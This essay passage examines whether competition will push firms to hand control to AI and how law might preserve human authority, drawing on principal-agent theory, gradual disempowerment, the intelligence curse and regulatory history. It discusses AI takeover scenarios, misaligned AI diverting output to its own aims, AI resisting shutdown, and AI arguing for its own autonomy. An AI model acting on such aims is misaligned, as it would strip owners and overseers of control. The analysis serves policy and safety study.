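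Anthropic may be the best example of a firm gaining an edge by delegating to AI. Its models have been improving almost twice as fast as before, and METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's role in research. A gain of that size could decide a race between AI developers. But it came mainly from AI that assisted people, the arrangement that should lose out if the premise is right. METR also did not compare Anthropic with a rival that delegated less.

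None of these studies followed competing firms over time to see whether those that delegated more to AI grew at the others' expense. A good study would measure how much each firm had delegated at the start, match it with similar rivals, and record sales and closures over several years. To test the claim about power, it would also need to compare firms whose owners can overrule their AI with firms whose owners cannot, which is impossible today because no established firms of the second kind exist.

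### What today's systems can tell us about better ones

Barnett and colleagues can accept nearly all of this evidence, because their prediction is about the long run and a survey from 2026 can't refute it. Demirer and colleagues also accept that the gap between writing software and selling it could narrow if better models write code that needs less review, or take over the review and release stages.

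Measurements of AI's abilities go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored so high that the test could barely measure further improvement. A study that ended before the latest models came out may therefore underestimate how much a firm could now delegate to AI.

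Extrapolating from recent growth is no safer. The share of research tasks that Claude leads rose from about 1 to 26 per cent in six months. If it kept growing by the same number of percentage points, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached 100 per cent by mid-November 2026, which is very hard to reconcile with METR's finding that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants in October. Even at 100 per cent, a person would still supervise every task under the definition used.

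Outsiders have little to check such forecasts against. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that almost all information about AI automating AI research comes from what companies choose to release, which is patchy. It concludes that outsiders may be unable to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance.

People's behavior under pressure may be a better guide to the future than AI's current abilities. When AI produced more code than reviewers could read, one company accepted more approvals without comment and let AI do most of the reviewing. Better AI would produce still more work and make fewer obvious mistakes, so a manager in the same position would have even more reason to stop checking. Firms will therefore probably keep delegating routine approvals as AI improves.

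These studies don't show whether owners would go further and give up the power to overrule AI. The managers studied had good reason to keep the final say, since they knew that AI still made mistakes they could catch. None has yet had to decide whether to keep it when the AI makes better decisions than they do and a rival has already given it up.

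## Whether owners who delegate to AI keep their power

Shareholders do not run the companies they own. A retired nurse whose pension fund holds airline shares has never set a fare or bought a plane, but her pension still grows with the airline's profits. If people can leave all the work to managers and remain the owners, perhaps they could do the same with AI. Competition could then push people out of nearly every job without bringing about AI succession.

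### Interest without power

Ownership has two parts, which this objection treats as one. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, distinguished an owner's interests in a business, meaning what she stands to gain from it, from her powers over it. A child who inherits a factory has a very large interest in it but almost no power over it. That power belongs mostly to the child's guardian, who stands to gain little from the factory. Means called this power "control" and separated it from management, the daily work of running the business.

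He thought that control belongs, in practice, to whoever can choose the board of directors. Henry Ford and his family owned the whole Ford Motor Company, so they had both the financial interest and the power. The Van Sweringen brothers had far more power than financial interest. They held a controlling share of a company that held a controlling share of another, and so on down a chain. By 1930 an investment of less than $20 million gave them control of eight large railways with assets of over $2 billion. Other investors had put in more than 99 per cent of the money and had almost no say.

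Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle developed this work into a book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). According to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, they concluded that shareholders' only real power was to sell their shares, and that the threat of selling was a very imperfect restraint on managers. The nurse with the pension likewise has an interest in the airline but no power over it. Her example shows that people could keep their income after handing their work to AI, but not that they would keep making the decisions.

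### How owners keep managers honest

Principal–agent theory helps explain why managers have not simply taken the companies they run. Economists use it to study what happens when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and usually knows more about the work.

Suppose two sisters inherit a hotel in a distant city and hire a manager. He could give the laundry contract to his cousin at an inflated price and pocket £30,000. If the sisters found out, they would dismiss him, which would cost him £60,000 in lost earnings, and a court would make him pay £40,000. Even a manager who cares only about money will stay honest if

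$$p\,(D+F)>g,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the sisters find out, $D$ is what dismissal costs him, $F$ is the court's penalty and $g$ is his gain from cheating. Here he stays honest if the chance of discovery is above 30 per cent.

Owners can change this calculation with several safeguards. Accounts and audits raise the chance of discovery, and courts impose the penalty. The sisters' right to dismiss the manager is a threat only if they can hire someone else to run the hotel.

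### When the manager is an AI

Now suppose an AI system runs the hotel better than anyone the sisters could hire. They can see the profit, but they can't tell whether it should have been higher or whether a given contract was good. If their chance of noticing a bad contract falls to 2 per cent, the penalties would have to total more than £1.5 million to deter the same £30,000 fraud. Software also has no salary to lose and no savings for a court to take. The threat of shutdown could deter it only if it had goals that a shutdown would stop it from achieving, and then it would also have a reason to resist.

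The sisters do have an advantage that no employer has had before, because a developer can try to train the AI to pursue its owners' goals. If the training works, they have no conflict of interest to guard against. They could also test the system in a thousand simulated hotels, read every message it sends, and go back to last year's version if they dislike this year's. They could learn more from these checks than from any job interview, provided the system behaves the same way outside tests.

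The sisters could still sue the developer for harm they can prove. But to prove that the AI had managed the hotel badly, they would have to show what a good manager would have done, and they might need another AI to work that out. Replacing the system could be easier than replacing a person, because software doesn't need a notice period. But if most hotels use systems from two or three developers, the replacement may have the same fault, and few people may still know how to run a hotel.

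The sisters would therefore keep the legal right to dismiss their manager but might never know when to use it. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects this problem to affect the whole economy. Investors who own a little of everything have little reason to study any one company, and AI managers would be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with each other than the people overseeing them. Human owners could then lose practical control long before AI systems owned more than people did.

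### What happened to the landowners

Beren also doubts that people would keep owning most of the economy. He compares them to the landed aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats controlled politics and owned nearly all the capital, which the new industries needed on a huge scale. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without violence.

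He explains this partly by the arrival of new kinds of capital. Factories and railways grew far faster than farms, and many of them belonged to newcomers who started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so the old rich struggled to buy in and missed most of the growth. Landowners also couldn't charge the newcomers everything a site was worth, because they didn't know how productive the factories would be and the newcomers did. Beren expects owners to face the same difficulty with AI. He thinks their fortunes would probably still grow, but that even a small leak of wealth to AI would steadily shrink their share of the economy. If people lose 1 per cent of their share in each round of investment, they will have half of it left after 69 rounds and 37 per cent after a hundred.

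The share falls towards zero only if nothing flows back. Suppose that in each round people lose a fraction $l$ of their share to AI, and taxes return a fraction $m$ of AI's share to people. The human share then settles at

$$\frac{m}{l+m}.$$

If AI gains 1 per cent each round and taxes return 10 per cent, people end up with about 91 per cent of the economy. This requires a government that is able and willing to collect the tax, so AI's gains make people's share a question of politics rather than investment.

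The aristocrats also lost their place to other people, who could own factories, sign contracts and vote. Any money an AI system earns today goes to its owner. The history is good evidence that those who own most of the economy now may not own most of it in a century, but much weaker evidence that machines would come to own more than humans as a whole.

### What institutions need people for

Even a government that taxes AI might stop serving its citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state have served people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people.

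Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Most people earn the money they spend by working. If AI does the work, they lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on. A belief that destroyed the community holding it tended to disappear too, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. If AI systems write, select and spread most stories and ideas, a harmful ideology could thrive without healthy believers.

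States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. With AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, he would need fewer officers and could stop a protest before it began.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another moves the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it censors harmful AI propaganda, it gains power over what citizens believe. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Each loss of human influence makes the others harder to reverse, even if no AI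 system seeks power and nobody plans the result.

People might be richer than ever while their share of influence shrank, or AI might outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how quickly any of this would happen. Their argument is much stronger on why institutions might neglect most people than on who would be in charge afterwards. A government that no longer needed its citizens could serve AI systems, or a president and his allies.

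### The intelligence curse

Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil, have little need of their citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future AI economy to these states. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools because educated workers earn more, while one that lives on oil needs little more than a way to get the oil to the port. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI income to lose their reason to invest in people, a problem they call the intelligence curse.

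The resource curse could be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives a ruler some reason to prepare his people for other work, while AI would keep improving. Oil states also need some workers and soldiers, whose jobs AI could do.

But rentier states have turned out very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, because the president's small circle kept the money.

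Norway did better still, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. In a study that Drago and Laine cite, Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The lesson for AI is that institutions matter a great deal and are much easier to build before the money arrives. Drago and Laine draw a similar conclusion and reject the view that the curse is inevitable.

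In all of these countries, good or bad, people control the oil. Drago and Laine likewise expect the powerful actors of an AI economy to be "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)". In the most extreme company they describe, AI has replaced every employee, including the chief executive, but a board of directors makes the decision to replace him. They also expect money to buy more than ever, since anyone who can pay for the chips can copy the best AI researcher, whereas today's star scientists are scarce and hard to hire. People who own capital when AI replaces workers would then keep their advantage permanently. Beren forecasts the opposite, that the old owners' share of the economy will dwindle. Drago and Laine assume that AI works for its owners, while Beren thinks that some AI systems will come to work for themselves.

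### Power in a few hands

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would concentrate power among a few people rather than disempower everyone. If nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among countless copies would keep those wages close to the cost of their computing power, and governments could tax the rest. As long as people had most of the money, companies and creators would still have to please them.

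Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who lead the American and Chinese governments and the main AI companies could lose their power. If their AI does what they want and tells them the truth, it would warn them before they lost control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He thinks humanity as a whole could still lose power even if researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. But he guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

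Kulveit replied in the discussion below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who are formally in charge may not have real power. British tax collectors work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say over customs duties. In the Middle Ages he had a good deal of say and could spend the money. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, and its ministers to approve whatever the AI recommends. If the AI served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects citizens and officials to resist.

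Something similar could happen in companies. *The Separation of Ownership and Control* traces how economists since Irving Fisher have treated a firm as having only one goal, to increase its own value, whatever its individual shareholders would prefer. An AI that ran a company on this principle would do its job perfectly without following the wishes of any particular person.

Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and to Louis XVI of France. This history does make a bloodless transfer to AI look less likely, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's main claim, that an office can keep its title and revenue after its holder has stopped making the decisions.

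Davidson replied by asking why ministers would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. They might, if they could tell that its advice had begun to favour the institution over them. The sisters had the same difficulty, and Davidson's own example is a worse case of it. He points out that competition need not make anyone give AI its own capital, because he could compete by letting his AI systems earn as much as possible for him with no oversight. In Means's terms, he would keep his whole interest in the business and give up all his power over it. That arrangement would be safe only while the AI's goals matched his, and he would have no way of knowing if they stopped matching.

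His reply therefore works well if AI is reliably aligned and its owners can verify this. Without that assurance, the few people at the top may be in no better position than the sisters.

### Three possible outcomes

Discussions of lost control often run together futures that differ in who holds the final say.

| Outcome | Who holds most resources | Who can overrule the AI | A partial comparison today |
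|---|---|---|---|
| Broad human control | Most people, directly or through a government they elect | Voters, courts, shareholders | Norway's oil fund |
| Control by a few humans | A small group of owners or officials | That group | Equatorial Guinea's oil |
| AI succession | AI systems | Nobody, in practice | None |

The last two are different predictions, though they might feel much the same to someone outside the ruling group. A human ruler can change his mind, lose a war or die, and his subjects may be able to overthrow him. The intelligence curse and most of the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* point towards control by a few humans. Inequality would probably grow even without a coup. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman can buy shares in xAI, while an American worker can't buy them directly through a retirement account. Trammell expects such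 private investments to remain an advantage of the rich.

Rule by a few people could make AI succession either less or more likely. Davidson points out that a small group can coordinate more easily than hundreds of companies and officials. But it also has fewer people to spot mistakes, and its members might not care what happened after they were gone. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI then take over and do as it pleases. If some leaders made that bargain to get ahead, their rivals would feel pressure to make it too.

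### What control by AI would take

Competition can remove people from an institution's work, and it may remove much of the institution's reason to serve them. It does not by itself transfer property and final authority to AI systems, though it may make that transfer more likely.

The systems may be misaligned and use the authority people delegate to them for purposes people didn't choose. Competition could encourage this if safe AI performed worse than unsafe AI. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects the performance gap to be so large that companies would not use a reliable method of alignment even if they had one. Davidson tried to construct a scenario in which competition leads to misaligned AI. About twenty companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more sell products based on it. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives its owner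 a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99 per cent of what it produces to its own aims. People who complain are mostly ignored, because others take the warnings as personal attacks. Davidson found the scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because a mild misalignment would take years to do its damage, and people could set millions of AI researchers to work on it in that time.

Some people might also hand over power because they think it right. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful world in which humans and AI share power. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* wrote that AI agents may deserve control of the future just as human children do. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse to hand control to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people. A voluntary transfer would count as succession, but it would not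 support strong inevitability because people would have chosen it. The choice could be less free than it looked if AI systems produced most of what people read and argued for their own advancement, as Voltaire and other commoners once persuaded some aristocrats to give up privileges. One of Davidson's readers doubts that AI systems would win the argument so easily. He suggests that if people prefer stories that take their side, a group with 1 per cent of the AI writers could make such stories about as engaging as anything the other 99 per cent produced.

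Finally, AI systems would need some way to own resources, though they could control a great deal without owning anything. An AI that voted the Van Sweringens' shares would have directed over $2 billion of railways on behalf of owners who had put in less than $20 million. But the shares would still belong to people, who could sell them or take back the vote if they knew they should. For AI to own most of the world's wealth, governments would have to let AI systems own property, allow companies with no human owners, or become too weak to enforce their own laws.

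Competition gives owners little reason to ask for such a law. An owner whose AI keeps a tenth of the profits has less to reinvest than a rival whose AI keeps nothing. This would change only if AI worked better when it could keep what it earned, as many companies believe their human managers do. Even Beren, who expects human owners to lose most of their power, sees little direct economic incentive to build AI that works for itself. He thinks such AI is more likely to come from mistakes, malicious people, or companies granting their systems a little more autonomy each year.

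## Whether law can change what markets reward

AI systems cannot own property today because no government lets them. Law also determines which ways of competing are profitable. A butcher could undercut his rivals by selling spoiled meat, but an inspector would close his shop, so butchers compete on price, quality and opening hours.

A law could protect human control of AI in the same way. Rivals could undercut a supermarket chain that paid for staff able to take over buying from its software, so the law could require every chain to pay for them. If that added 1 per cent to costs, a £100 basket would cost about £1 more everywhere, and no chain would lose customers to a less careful one. The market premise therefore assumes either that nobody will pass such laws or that competition will gradually undo them.

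### Competition between governments

A government may relax its rules to attract factories, and its neighbours may relax theirs to keep the ones they have. They can all end up with weaker rules than they wanted and no more factories than before. Political scientists call this a race to the bottom. The standard example is American company law. A company can register in one state and do business in all of them, so states competed for registration fees by writing rules that suited managers, and Delaware attracted the most companies.

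In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan (2002) review the evidence and find little sign that countries weaken their rules to compete for business. Strict environmental rules have hardly affected where firms locate, partly because complying costs most firms little. Air quality improved in the big cities of China, Brazil and Mexico while trade expanded. However, governments might have passed even stricter rules if they had not feared losing business, and that effect is hard to measure.

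David Vogel argued in 1995 that trade can make rules stricter. He called this the "California effect", after the state whose car emission standards spread to others. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large, rich market has to meet that market's standards. Building one kind of car is often cheaper than building two, so the company builds the cleaner car for everyone. It then gains if its own government imposes the standard on domestic rivals who haven't yet paid for the change.

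*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with this effect among developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards. The political scientist Brian Greenhill and his co-authors similarly found that a country's labour rights depend less on how much it trades than on how well its trading partners protect workers.

According to Vogel and Kagan, the effect is strongest when the rule concerns the product rather than how people make it, the strict market is large compared with the exporter's own, access to that market is worth more than compliance costs, and the exporter's main foreign market is much stricter than its home market. When the European Union banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept its own rules because changing them would have cost too much, and it lost an important export market.

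The first condition matters most for AI. A law requiring human authority over AI could spread through services such as lending, because a foreign bank would have to comply to lend to people in the country with the law. It would spread much less easily to factories, because steel would look the same whether or not anyone could overrule the software running the furnace, just as it looks the same whether the furnace is clean or dirty.

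AI companies may also be unusually free to move. According to one analysis that Vogel and Kagan cite, multinational firms are likely to weaken national rules when their products or main inputs are similar, costs differ greatly between countries, and moving costs little. Unlike a steelworks, a trained model can be copied to a data centre abroad within hours. Evidence that factories stayed where they were is therefore only partly reassuring.

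### Child labour

British cotton mills in the early nineteenth century employed children because their wages were low and they were small enough to work beneath moving machines. An owner who replaced them with adults would have had higher costs than his competitors. Parliament limited children's hours in 1819 but appointed no inspectors, and many owners ignored the law. In 1833 it banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week, and created four inspectors. Owners could still easily evade the law because England did not register births nationally until 1837, which made a child's age hard to prove.

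Parliament tightened the rules in 1844, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers to ten hours of work a day. The economist Nassau Senior had warned ten years earlier that mills made their entire profit in the last hour of the working day. Yet British mills used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850. Economic historians disagree about how much the laws achieved, because better machines and rising wages were also reducing child labour.

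In the United States, mills in southern states with weak child labour laws undercut those in the north. Cloth made by children looks like any other cloth, so in 1916 Congress banned firms from shipping goods across state lines if their factories employed young children. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918, ruling that Congress could not use its power over trade to equalise conditions between states. Congress did not pass a lasting national law until 1938.

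Competition between states slowed child labour reform but did not reverse it. About 18 per cent of American children aged 10 to 15 worked in 1900, and fewer than 5 per cent did in 1930. By then, states had passed their own laws and made children attend school, and families had become richer. The comparison with AI is weaker on wealth, because richer parents wanted their children out of the mills, while richer companies have no similar reason to want people back in charge.

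### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, did not burn, and were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A manufacturer that gave up CFCs alone would have had to charge more or sell a worse product. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to end production.

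The Montreal Protocol gave countries a commercial reason to join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Each country that joined therefore shrank the market open to those still outside. Poorer countries got ten extra years to phase out CFCs and a fund that paid for the switch.

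DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes that cost more, which few customers would buy while CFCs stayed legal. Vogel and Kagan describe this type of coalition as an alliance of "Baptists", who want a rule on principle, and "bootleggers", who profit from it.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Some producers cheated. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down, and emissions fell again.

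AI is a harder case than CFCs because anyone can measure CFCs in the air, but nobody can measure from outside whether a company's managers could still overrule its software. A trade ban may also have to cover goods that contain no trace of the AI used to make them. The treaty's members considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that it was impracticable.

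Firms accepted the ban because a substitute let them keep making refrigerators at a reasonable price. This is encouraging because AI that people can overrule is a substitute for AI that they can't. If it costs only slightly more, companies will have little reason to fight a rule that applies to all of them.

### Minimum flight crews

Airlines would save money by flying with fewer pilots. The investment bank UBS estimated that pilotless planes would save the industry $35 billion a year, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. Whitley (2022) reported in *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot* that more than 40 countries had asked the UN's aviation body to help make single-pilot airliners possible.

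European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet. Manufacturers proposed letting one fly alone during cruise while the other slept, and AVweb's *Airbus, Cathay Pacific Developing Single-Pilot Long-Haul System* describes a project that aimed to certify the Airbus A350 for this by 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

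In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) used surveys, interviews and flight simulators to assess the risks of leaving one pilot alone at the controls. In one simulation, co-pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and sensors cannot yet detect this as accurately as a person can. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. In one simulated flight, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot returned. The lone pilot also couldn't leave to use the toilet during a solo period of up to two and a half hours.

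EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, and turned to better technology for two-pilot crews. The commercial pressure may also have been weaker than it looked. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit, because the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same and the new equipment would cost money. Work on automation continues, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

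Rules about crews have loosened before. Airliners once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. American pilots' unions resisted the removal of the flight engineer so strongly that United Airlines flew its Boeing 737s with crews of three until 1981, though the aircraft needed only two, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. That year a presidential task force concluded unanimously that safety did not justify a third crew member (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*). In 1980, jets with crews of two had made 42 per cent of scheduled airline departures, and American carriers had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights on their certified routes.

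Competition did not weaken this rule, because airlines had to show that a smaller crew was safe. But the rule keeps people in the cockpit only while they make flying safer. If a machine proves to be a better second pilot, the same standard will let airlines replace the person. A law that justified human control of AI only by safety would weaken in the same way as AI improved. To last, it would have to treat human authority as valuable in itself. Constitutions do this when they leave taxes and war to elected politicians, even though a panel of experts might choose better.

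### Trading halts after the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 a program began selling $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the American stock market. Other programs bought them and quickly sold them on, and prices collapsed. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. The contracts stopped falling only after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds.

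No trader could have solved this problem alone, because a firm that paused to think would have lost money to faster ones. Within weeks, American regulators approved five-minute pauses for any large company's shares that rose or fell 10 per cent in five minutes. They later replaced this rule with bands that limit the prices at which shares can trade. They also required brokers to run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. In 2013 Knight Capital became the first firm to pay a penalty under that requirement, for the software failure that had nearly ruined it the year before.

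Compliance with trading pauses is nearly automatic, because the exchanges' computers reject forbidden trades and speed gives a firm no advantage when nobody can trade. Market-wide pauses stopped share trading four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. The system misfired on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 pauses left some funds trading far below the value of the shares they held.

Software starts most of these pauses, but officials and exchanges chose the limits and can change them, and traders can use the pause to decide what to do. Machines kept doing the trading, and nobody had to match their speed. Of the four cases, this is the most promising for combining delegation with final human authority. But it depends on nearly all trades passing through exchanges and other venues that regulators license. AI systems running shops, farms and factories would have no such common gateway,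 although payment networks and large data centres might serve as partial ones.

### Paying for a better substitute

Governments can also change what markets reward by paying for the technology they prefer. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, and governments subsidised them until they could compete. A German law passed in 2000 guaranteed producers a high price for solar electricity for twenty years.

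The subsidies worked because making solar panels gets cheaper with experience. Their price has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled, so after ten doublings it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, of what it was. People who bought early panels at high prices helped make later ones cheaper. Renewables make up close to half of the world's generating capacity but produce only about a third of its electricity, because sunshine and wind are intermittent. Drago's figure of close to half for electricity production is therefore too high.

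This example weakens Barnett and colleagues' irreplaceable-advantage test, because governments can help create a good substitute rather than wait for one. Solar power was a poor substitute for coal when governments began to support it, and their support helped make it a good one.

Similarly, a government could subsidise the tools and practices that let people overrule AI. It could pay for software that explains an AI system's decisions to its owners, fallback systems that several supermarket chains could share, and regular drills in which staff take over from the machines. If these got cheaper with use, firms would gain less by skipping them.

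### Laws that keep a person in charge of AI

Some governments have begun to require by law that people keep authority over AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, lending, education and policing. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. Its rules could therefore spread abroad, as California's emission standards did, because companies want access to a market of some 450 million people.

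These duties have not yet taken effect. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of the delay argued that technical standards were not ready and that the burden would hurt European companies. The second argument reflects the kind of pressure that a race to the bottom would produce. But the EU delayed the duty of human oversight rather than repealing it, so the better test will come in December 2027.

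California moved in the opposite direction on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 July 2027 and that managers can't merely approve a system's decision but must support it with other evidence, such as a personnel file or a colleague's review. Employers that relied mainly on AI must also give workers written notice naming a person who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026).

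Requiring separate evidence is a sensible response to reviewers who approve whatever the software recommends. But a manager could still search the file for anything that supports the recommendation, and an employer could deny that it relied *mainly* on AI. State officials and local prosecutors will have to judge such claims.

Business pressure shaped the law. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, and the final version dropped protections for gig workers and a requirement that employers warn staff that an AI system will affect their work, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). On the day he signed the final version, Newsom also signed a law that forbids hospitals and clinics to let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

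The European and Californian rules protect the individuals a decision affects. They do not require that people be able to take back control of a whole company, so a firm could comply with all of them while its directors lost the practical ability to run it. To prevent succession, governments would also need rules that preserve that ability, such as requirements for tested fallback plans, which regulators already impose on some banks.

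### Countries that refuse the rule

The strongest objection to relying on law is that no law covers the whole world. Barnett and colleagues argue that any nation that does not adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. A country that banned full automation might keep its people in charge of a shrinking share of the world's wealth, and eventually lose its independence to a country that allowed it.

How far a country would fall behind by restricting AI depends on what the law forbids. Suppose two economies start at the same size. If the unrestricted one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 9 per cent because its people keep the final say over AI, the first will be about 20 per cent larger after twenty years. If the law also banned most automation and held growth to 5 per cent, the first would be about two and a half times as large. And if full automation brought growth of 30 per cent a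 year, as some economists think possible, a country growing at 5 per cent would end up about one-seventieth the size of its rival. These rates are invented, but they show how a law protecting human authority could keep a country close to its rivals in size even if a ban on automation would not.

Trade rules could offset a small difference in cost. Suppose a factory that nobody can overrule makes shoes for £40 a pair, and one under human control makes them for £42. A £2 border charge on the first factory's shoes would protect the second factory in its home market. The EU already does something similar for carbon. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods have owed a charge for the emissions from making them. A charge on shoes would not help the factory under human control to sell in countries without the law, so it would work much better if several large economies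 adopted it together. The United States and the EU account for more than 40 per cent of world output, and few exporters could afford to lose both markets.

Inspectors would also need to check foreign factories. That is already hard for carbon emissions and would be harder for human control, because a factory could employ someone to sit in the control room and never intervene. Vogel and Kagan describe two cases that suggest which rules can spread anyway. A few financial centres gained by agreeing on capital requirements for banks even before others joined, and the benefits grew as more did. A common European tax on interest payments failed because it needed many countries to join from the start. Human oversight of lending or medicine is more like the first case, since each country can protect its own citizens without waiting for others, while a limit on automation in export industries is more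 like the second.

Market access also loses its power if the gap becomes very large. The California effect depends on the largest markets having the strictest rules, but rich countries have sometimes spread looser ones, as in finance. If the country without a law grew to seventy times the size of the others, they would need its customers more than it needed theirs, and its rules would spread instead. Governments would therefore have to agree on trade rules early, while the countries that wanted them still had most of the customers.

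Trade rules help least with military power. An army does not need access to its enemy's market, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Sanctions can make a rival poorer but cannot make its generals keep people in command. That would take an agreement like those on nuclear weapons. Without one, a country could still keep its civilian economy under human authority, with modestly slower growth. Its army would face a harder choice about keeping people in command if a rival's weapons could act faster than any person could overrule them.
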